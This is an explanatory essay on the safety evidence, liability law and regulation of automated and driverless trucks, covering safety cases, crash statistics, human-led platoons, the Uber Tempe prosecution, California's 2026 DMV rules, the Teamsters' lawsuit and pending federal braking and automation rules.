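A safety case can provide evidence before trucks have driven enough miles to show how safe they are. It is a structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough for particular conditions, in which the company lists the hazards, explains how the truck handles each one and supports the explanation with tests. A track test can show in an afternoon that a truck doesn't brake for an unlit trailer at night, before that fault kills anyone. Aurora ran more than four million tests before its early 2026 release.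 Passing all of them would establish a failure rate below about one in 1.3 million, but only for situations like those in the tests, which the company chose.

Waymo's construction-zone problem shows the risk of relying on a company's own assurance. Waymo had identified the hazard, recalled its cars and changed its software before the November incidents. An outside reviewer with access to the tests might also have missed the remaining weakness, but the public would have had more than the company's word. The Truck Safety Coalition, a campaign group quoted by Land Line, complains of a "scarcity of information" about driverless trucks. Better reporting would also help. Mueller notes that IIHS wants NHTSA to make fleets report their mileage every month.

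### Human error and the human-led platoon

IIHS researchers estimated that only about a third of crashes came from mistakes that automated vehicles would avoid simply by seeing better than people and never being incapacitated. They based this on more than 5,000 police-reported crashes, according to Automotive Fleet. Supporters of driverless vehicles often argue that removing the human would prevent most crashes because human error causes them. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* reports that driver error is the last failure in the chain of events before more than nine out of ten crashes. But to prevent the crashes that better perception would not, engineers would have to make the vehicles put safety ahead of speed and convenience. Otherwise, a driverless truck could follow too closely to save time, just as a human driver might.

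The argument also accounts for the errors drivers make but not the crashes they prevent. When a driver steers around a sofa on the highway, for example, no one files a crash report. Software would have to avoid these crashes too, and it might introduce errors of its own.

Lu and colleagues collected 53 major truck crashes in North America between 2021 and 2026 from official investigations and news reports. They attribute 31 (58.5%) to truck drivers and 13 (24.5%) to other vehicles, with mechanical failures and bad weather each accounting for less than 10%. They still argue for keeping a human driver in the first truck of a platoon, with automated trucks following it. The driver would handle unusual situations, winter roads and remote areas, and the following trucks could later learn to drive alone.

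The crash sample can't show how often truck drivers cause crashes in general, because investigators and journalists choose unusual and terrible crashes, and those with an obvious culprit may attract more attention. FMCSA's national figures on critical events suggest the opposite pattern, although they don't measure fault.

Some of the classifications are doubtful too. The 31 crashes attributed to truck drivers seem to include a tunnel fire in Wyoming that began when a pickup went out of control. Lu and colleagues give a rollover in British Columbia as an example of illegal overtaking, but the headline of the news report they cite refers to brake failure. Moving both to other categories would still leave truck drivers responsible for 29 of the 53 crashes.

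Even if the numbers were right, they wouldn't support a human-led platoon. None of the 53 crashes is presented as a test of platooning, and if truck drivers cause most major crashes, putting one in charge of several trucks could multiply the damage. The case for human judgement in winter is especially weak on this evidence, because several of the crashes that Lu and colleagues blame on drivers involved driving too fast or handling the truck badly on wet or icy roads.

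A better argument for the design, which doesn't depend on the crash data, is that the lead driver steers and brakes with automation as a backup, and so avoids the long, passive monitoring that people do badly. A driver who sees an icy bridge can slow the whole platoon. But the person in the first truck can't do much about a car that cuts in between the second and third, or about a failure like the one in Calvert and colleagues' hypothetical platoon, where the following truck couldn't copy the leader's swerve. Each following truck would still need to detect hazards and brake on its own, and it would need a leader less as it became more reliable at doing so.

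A fair trial would compare human-led platoons, assisted drivers and driverless trucks on the same roads, and count every truck's crashes. Lu and colleagues propose platoons partly as a safe way to gather such evidence, which is reasonable as long as nobody treats the proposal itself as evidence.

### The rest of the driver's job

In November 2024, a wheel came off a dump truck near Chilliwack, British Columbia, and hit an oncoming SUV. Lu and colleagues blame a poor inspection before the trip. Truck drivers are supposed to check brakes, tyres, lights and loads before setting off, and skilled steering cannot make up for a fault missed at that stage.

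Operators of driverless trucks can have depot staff do the inspections. A specialist who inspects trucks all day may well do it better than a driver in a hurry, and the Chilliwack crash shows that having a driver doesn't guarantee a good inspection. Problems that develop on the road are harder to catch without a driver. A truck can monitor its own brakes, steering and computers, and Waabi's system does so continuously. But a tractor may pull a different trailer every day, and an old trailer might have no sensor for a hot wheel bearing or a slipping strap. On a 1,000-mile run without a rest stop, nobody walks round the truck unless the operator arranges it.

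When a truck breaks down on a highway, federal rules also require the driver to put out warning triangles. A driverless truck has nobody to do this, so in 2026 FMCSA granted an exemption that lets Level 4 trucks use warning beacons on the cab while stopped on the shoulder. Aurora argued that the beacons would probably be at least as safe as triangles. They work immediately, and nobody has to walk along a live highway to set them up. But a triangle placed well behind the truck can warn drivers before they come round a bend and see the truck. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association and truck safety groups opposed the exemption.

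Emergencies require the widest range of skills. A driver can call for help, pull someone from a car, use a fire extinguisher, or tell firefighters what is in the trailer. Remote staff can make the call and pass on the cargo list if the truck has a connection, but they can't do the physical work. Lu and colleagues point out that connections and emergency services may both be poor in remote areas. An injured motorist there could wait a long time for the next person to arrive. Driverless vehicles must also deal with the police, as the Waymo incident on Interstate 280 showed, and with failures that affect many vehicles at once. CBS News reports that Waymo's taxis shut down during a power outage in San Francisco. The same failure in a fleet of trucks could leave dozens stopped on highways with nobody aboard to move them.

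None of these jobs requires a person to watch the steering for hours. A Level 4 system could drive while an attendant on board checks the load, deals with breakdowns and helps in an emergency. This would keep many of the benefits of having a person there without relying on that person to stay alert, but it would lose much of the labour saving that makes driverless freight attractive and put one more person at risk in a crash.

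## Laws on who must be in the cab and who answers for a crash

US lawmakers and regulators are deciding whether self-driving trucks should still carry a person. Their decision will affect who pays and who can be prosecuted after a crash, because crash law developed on the assumption that a person was driving. States make most of that law, so the details vary, but the basic duties are similar nationwide.

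### What the driver, carrier and manufacturer owe

A driver must take reasonable care, and switching on driver assistance doesn't reduce that duty. At Level 2 or below, a driver who hits a stopped car will rarely escape blame by saying that the truck should have braked. Federal rules also forbid truck drivers to use a hand-held phone while driving and require them to stop if the weather makes it too dangerous to continue. Federal law bars employers from punishing a driver who refuses to operate an unsafe truck.

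A trucking company is liable for an employee's careless driving on the job even if the company did nothing wrong. It can also be liable for its own failings, such as poor training, worn brakes or schedules that leave no time for rest. Most trucking companies that haul freight between states must have at least $750,000 of insurance, which may not cover even one serious injury.

A manufacturer is liable for defects. A product can be defective because the factory built it wrongly, because a safer design was practical, or because the company didn't warn people about a danger. A system that doesn't prevent a crash isn't necessarily defective. Ford's cruise control was designed not to respond to stopped vehicles at high speed, so an injured person would have to challenge the design or the warnings.

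### One crash under three arrangements

Suppose a loaded truck travelling at 65 mph on a clear day hits a car stopped in its lane. Under the earlier assumptions, the truck needs 425 feet to stop. The injured motorist's losses come to $6 million.

Liability is fairly simple to assign when the truck has only a forward collision warning. If the alarm sounds 5 seconds before impact, at 477 feet, and the driver is reading a text and doesn't look up, the driver is negligent and the carrier pays. The manufacturer has a strong defence because the warning came in time. A late warning wouldn't excuse the driver, whose job was to watch the road without relying on an alarm. The carrier's position would be worse if a cab camera had often recorded this driver texting and no supervisor had acted.

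Now suppose the driver is supervising partial automation that doesn't respond to stationary vehicles at this speed. The driver is looking ahead but expects the truck to brake, and starts to react only when the car is 300 feet away. That is 1.3 seconds too late, and the truck hits the car at 43 mph. The driver had a duty to act without a prompt, so he or she is probably still negligent and the carrier still pays. But the motorist also has a case against the manufacturer, especially if the manual didn't mention the limitation. The carrier may also be at fault for how it trained the driver.

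A jury can divide the fault between the driver and the manufacturer. In 2025, a federal jury in Miami considered a fatal 2019 crash in which a Tesla driver using Autopilot had been reaching for a dropped phone. It assigned about two-thirds of the fault to the driver and one-third to Tesla, and awarded $200 million in punitive damages against the company. With the same split of the $6 million, the carrier would owe $4 million for its driver's share and the manufacturer would owe $2 million. In some states, the motorist could collect the full amount from either company. Tesla contested the verdict, and another jury might divide the fault for a truck crash quite differently.

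If a driverless truck hits a car it failed to recognise, there is no driver's mistake for the carrier to answer for. The motorist can sue the developer over a defect, or the carrier for something it did itself, such as sending the truck out with a damaged sensor. Either claim may be harder than suing over a driver's error. Phone records can prove that a driver was texting, but proving a software defect may require expert witnesses and data that the developer holds. The law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman have proposed that courts hold a "computer driver" to the same duty of care as a human and make the manufacturer liable for any breach. The motorist would then need to show only that a careful driver would have stopped.

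Contracts also affect which company ultimately pays for a crash. FleetOwner's *Kodiak and DTL Transport partner to deploy 75 autonomous trucks* describes a deal in which the carrier pays the developer a fee per mile. An agreement like this can require one company to reimburse the other, but it normally can't take away an injured third party's right to sue.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a person working with an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the technology and the company behind it. For example, Elish argued that public accounts of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447 focused on the operators' errors and paid less attention to how the systems had contributed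 to them.

A truck driver supervising partial automation could easily be in this position. The system takes away the work that kept the driver alert, and after a crash the manufacturer can point to the manual's instruction to watch the road.

Some developers made a similar argument. Transport Topics' *Defining Driver Responsibility When Trucks Begin to Drive Themselves*, published soon after the Uber crash in Tempe, quotes Kartik Tiwari of Starsky Robotics as saying that developers must define in advance when and where they need a human, and that it was "clearly the wrong assumption" to expect a person to step in whenever the machine failed. Jason Roycht of the supplier Bosch said partial automation gave truck drivers a false sense of security while leaving them with a lot of responsibility. Starsky was building trucks with remote drivers, so it had a commercial reason to criticise supervision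 from the cab, but the Volvo test-track results support the criticism.

Those who favour holding drivers responsible reply that this is fair when a driver has the time to act, the information to recognise the danger and the power to do something about it. Responsibility also gives drivers a reason to check the brakes or refuse to cross an icy pass, and it lets an injured motorist claim for the driver's mistake without proving a software defect.

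The supervising driver in the example had enough time and a working brake pedal, but may not have known that the truck did not respond to stopped cars unless someone had explained it. In the imaginary platoon that Calvert and colleagues describe, the following driver was paying attention but had only 1.5 seconds to react, so it would be unfair to blame that driver. A rule that the person in the cab always answers for the crash would treat both drivers alike.

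Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 ties responsibility more closely to control. When an approved vehicle is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat isn't criminally responsible for how it drives. If the vehicle signals them to take over, they become responsible only after a set transition period, but that period can end before they fully understand the traffic.

### The prosecution of Uber's safety driver

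The Tempe crash is a difficult case for both sides. The safety driver could steer and brake, and would probably have had time to do so if they had been watching the road, but Uber had removed most of the other safeguards.

Uber settled with members of the victim's family less than two weeks after the crash. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury charged the safety driver with negligent homicide in 2020. Defence lawyers said the driver had only been listening to a television show and was looking at work messages on a second phone. In 2023, the driver pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

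It was fair to hold the driver partly responsible, because they neglected a job they were capable of doing at that moment. Elish's argument still applies, because it is about how people divide blame and doesn't require the operator to be innocent. The NTSB criticised several of Uber's decisions, but only the driver faced criminal charges. It is easier to prove a crime by one person with a phone than by a company whose decisions involved many people. Regulators can partly correct this imbalance if they have the power to penalise companies directly.

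### California's rules for heavy driverless trucks

California has given its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) some of that power. The state used to ban autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds, but on April 28, 2026, the DMV adopted rules that let companies test and deploy them. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a developer must complete 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before applying for commercial deployment.

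Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's guide, says 200,000 of the million miles must be in California. Developers must also prove they can pay damages and submit for the DMV's assessment a safety case covering at least 14 areas. The DMV can approve deployment only if it is satisfied that the truck poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define.

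The mileage requirement is a weak test of safety by itself, so the DMV has to rely mostly on the safety case. At the rate in Teoh's study, about one police-reportable crash per million highway miles, an average truck has a 61% chance of covering 500,000 miles without one. A truck that crashed twice as often would still have a 37% chance. Miles driven with a safety driver are even weaker evidence of how the truck would do alone, unless the DMV also examines what would have happened if the driver hadn't intervened.

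In California, driverless trucks may not carry bulk liquids, oversize loads or loads that need hazardous-material placards, or be used for household moves, according to *California sets rules for driverless trucking* (Cannon, 2026). They must also avoid local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, except on a direct route between places such as depots and fuel stations. Heavy driverless passenger vehicles remain mostly banned, though public bodies and universities may run transit vehicles of up to 14,001 pounds.

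Since July 2026, police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when an autonomous vehicle breaks a traffic law. The DMV can limit a fleet's size and speed, restrict where and in what weather it operates, or withdraw its permit. These powers can affect a company's business much more than a traffic ticket would, as the DMV's freeway ban on Waymo shows. Another law, signed in September, will require companies to provide technicians who can go to incidents, and will regulate where remote drivers work and how they are licensed. Most of it takes effect in July 2028, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

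In August, Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies to receive heavy-truck testing permits (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*). Kodiak began hauling produce along a 255-mile route from Fresno to Los Angeles on September 22. Ten trucks each making that round trip daily would cover 100,000 miles, half the California total, in about three weeks.

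### The Teamsters' lawsuit

The Teamsters union in California sued the DMV on August 5, 2026. Its main legal claim is that the DMV skipped a required economic assessment of its driverless truck rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California regulators rushed their decision on driverless trucks, Teamsters’ lawsuit says*, state agencies must carry out a detailed assessment of any rule whose costs or benefits exceed $50 million in a year. The union's lawyer puts the cost of the truck rules at more than $280 million in the first year. A court could agree with the union without deciding whether driverless trucks are safe.

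William Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, disputes that the DMV rushed, pointing to more than a year of proposals, hearings and revisions. R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026), an opinion piece from a free-market think tank, accepts that the procedural complaint may have merit. It objects that the union wants to restore the old ban and isn't asking for the missing study. The union's lawyer says the court should rescind the rules until the DMV completes a study and consults the public. Either way, a union victory would stop the trucks for a while.

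FreightWaves' *Teamsters suit tests California's driverless truck rules* reports that permit applications can continue while the case is pending, and no ruling appears to have come by early December. The November election may matter more than the lawsuit. Governor Gavin Newsom twice vetoed union-backed limits on driverless trucks, according to Engadget's *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*, but Xavier Becerra, who won the election and will succeed him in January, has promised to reverse the DMV's truck rules. FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* traces the regulations back to about 2014 and predicts that a quick reversal would be difficult. The new administration might also try to settle the lawsuit.

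### Separating safety from jobs

Teamsters (2026) argue that the dangers of Waymo's cars grow "exponentially" with trucks up to 16 times as heavy. A vehicle's kinetic energy rises in proportion to its weight, not exponentially, but it also rises with the square of its speed. A vehicle 16 times as heavy as a robotaxi therefore has about 108 times as much energy at 65 mph as the robotaxi has at 25 mph. A failure would have much worse consequences, but the robotaxi record can't establish how often trucks fail.

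The union also says the rules could eventually eliminate the jobs of more than 200,000 employees in California and the work of a similar number of self-employed drivers. The Los Angeles Times reports a much lower figure, more than 130,000 truck drivers employed in the state, but may be using a different definition. According to the union, the DMV estimated that no jobs would disappear, which is hard to believe if driverless freight succeeds. Riggs expects new jobs in fleet operations, maintenance and logistics, though a driver who loses a job in Fresno may not be able to get one.

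R Street accuses the union of using safety to disguise an argument about jobs. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the trucks are safe. Developers also have a financial interest in their safety claims. Kodiak's Daniel Goff says the California rules combine innovation with transparency and strong oversight, while the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association says the industry fights even minimal transparency. Independent crash data would do more to resolve the disagreement than either statement.

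If trucks without a driver proved safer, a person concerned only with safety would no longer want a driver aboard, but someone trying to protect livelihoods might reasonably still want one. The loss of so many jobs could justify a slower rollout, retraining or compensation, but it isn't evidence about crashes.

In 2023, the union backed a bill that would have required a human driver in every self-driving truck. Such a rule would preserve jobs, but it could also put those drivers in the position of Uber's safety driver if they had to watch the automation for hours. A state that wanted people aboard could instead require an attendant and hold the developer responsible for the driving.

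### Federal plans for a person aboard

The BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill, would require a person aboard some automated trucks and buses. According to Mondaq (2026), an automated vehicle carrying hazardous materials that need placards, or mainly children, would need a human operator on board. A Level 3 truck would need a qualified driver in the driver's seat.

The first requirement makes sense even if the vehicle drives perfectly, because someone may need to warn firefighters about a leaking tank or get children off a burning bus. The Level 3 requirement depends on a person taking over in time. The bill would count time spent monitoring an automated truck as driving time under the hours rules. Companies could then not treat supervision as rest, but an 11-hour limit is still far longer than anyone has shown people can monitor well.

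The bill would also make the transport department write a safety standard within two years. Manufacturers would have to show that an automated truck is at least as safe as a human-driven vehicle. This would be harder to show if the standard used sober drivers with assistance systems for the comparison rather than average drivers. The bill would confirm that federal law can override state safety rules for automated trucks too, which could make it harder for a state to require a driver in every truck.

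A House committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 in May 2026, but the full House never voted on it, so none of its requirements for a person aboard is law. According to Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026), Congress will probably extend the current transport law and leave the long-term bill to the new Congress that meets on January 3. Streetsblog USA's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026) reports that Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to chair the committee, has said negotiators won't start from scratch. Campaigners want Larsen to abandon the bill, partly because they think it would allow untested vehicles onto the road too quickly.

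The transport department's national strategy for automated vehicles, released on September 3, doesn't change any rules either. *What DOT's Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) describes it as a roadmap for 2026 to 2030. It includes plans for FMCSA to adapt rules on operation, inspection and maintenance that assume a human is driving. FMCSA had aimed to propose these changes in August but was still developing them in September, and no proposal appears to have followed by early December. Meanwhile, the agency has dealt with one obstacle through the five-year warning-triangle exemption.

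### The unfinished rule on emergency braking

A 2021 US law required the transport department to mandate automatic emergency braking on heavy trucks. In 2023, NHTSA and FMCSA proposed a rule, *Heavy Vehicle Automatic Emergency Braking; AEB Test Devices*, that would cover vehicles over 10,000 pounds. The agencies have missed the legal deadline. They planned to publish a revised proposal in July 2026, according to *FMCSA's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (Wiseman, 2026), but apparently had not done so by early December. The EU already requires automatic emergency braking on heavy trucks.

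Land Line's November 2026 article *NHTSA* sets out truckers' objections. Drivers told the agencies about trucks braking for a guardrail on a curve or the shadow of an overpass. Lewie Pugh of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association argued that a system that works on a car may not work on a truck, because a tanker full of moving liquid stops differently from a trailer of paper towels. These are good reasons to test the technology with different loads and to limit false activations, but Teoh's results for trucks that have the technology make them less convincing as reasons to have no requirement.

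NHTSA is also delaying its stricter braking standard for new cars and other light vehicles from September 2029 to September 2031 for major manufacturers. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology hadn't progressed as much as expected and that drivers needed to be able to trust it.

The revised truck proposal is supposed to cover maintenance as well as performance, so carriers could become responsible for keeping the brakes' sensors and software working. Until a rule takes effect, federal equipment rules allow a US carrier to buy a new heavy truck without emergency braking. After a rear-end crash, the injured motorist's lawyer could still argue that leaving it out was unreasonable.
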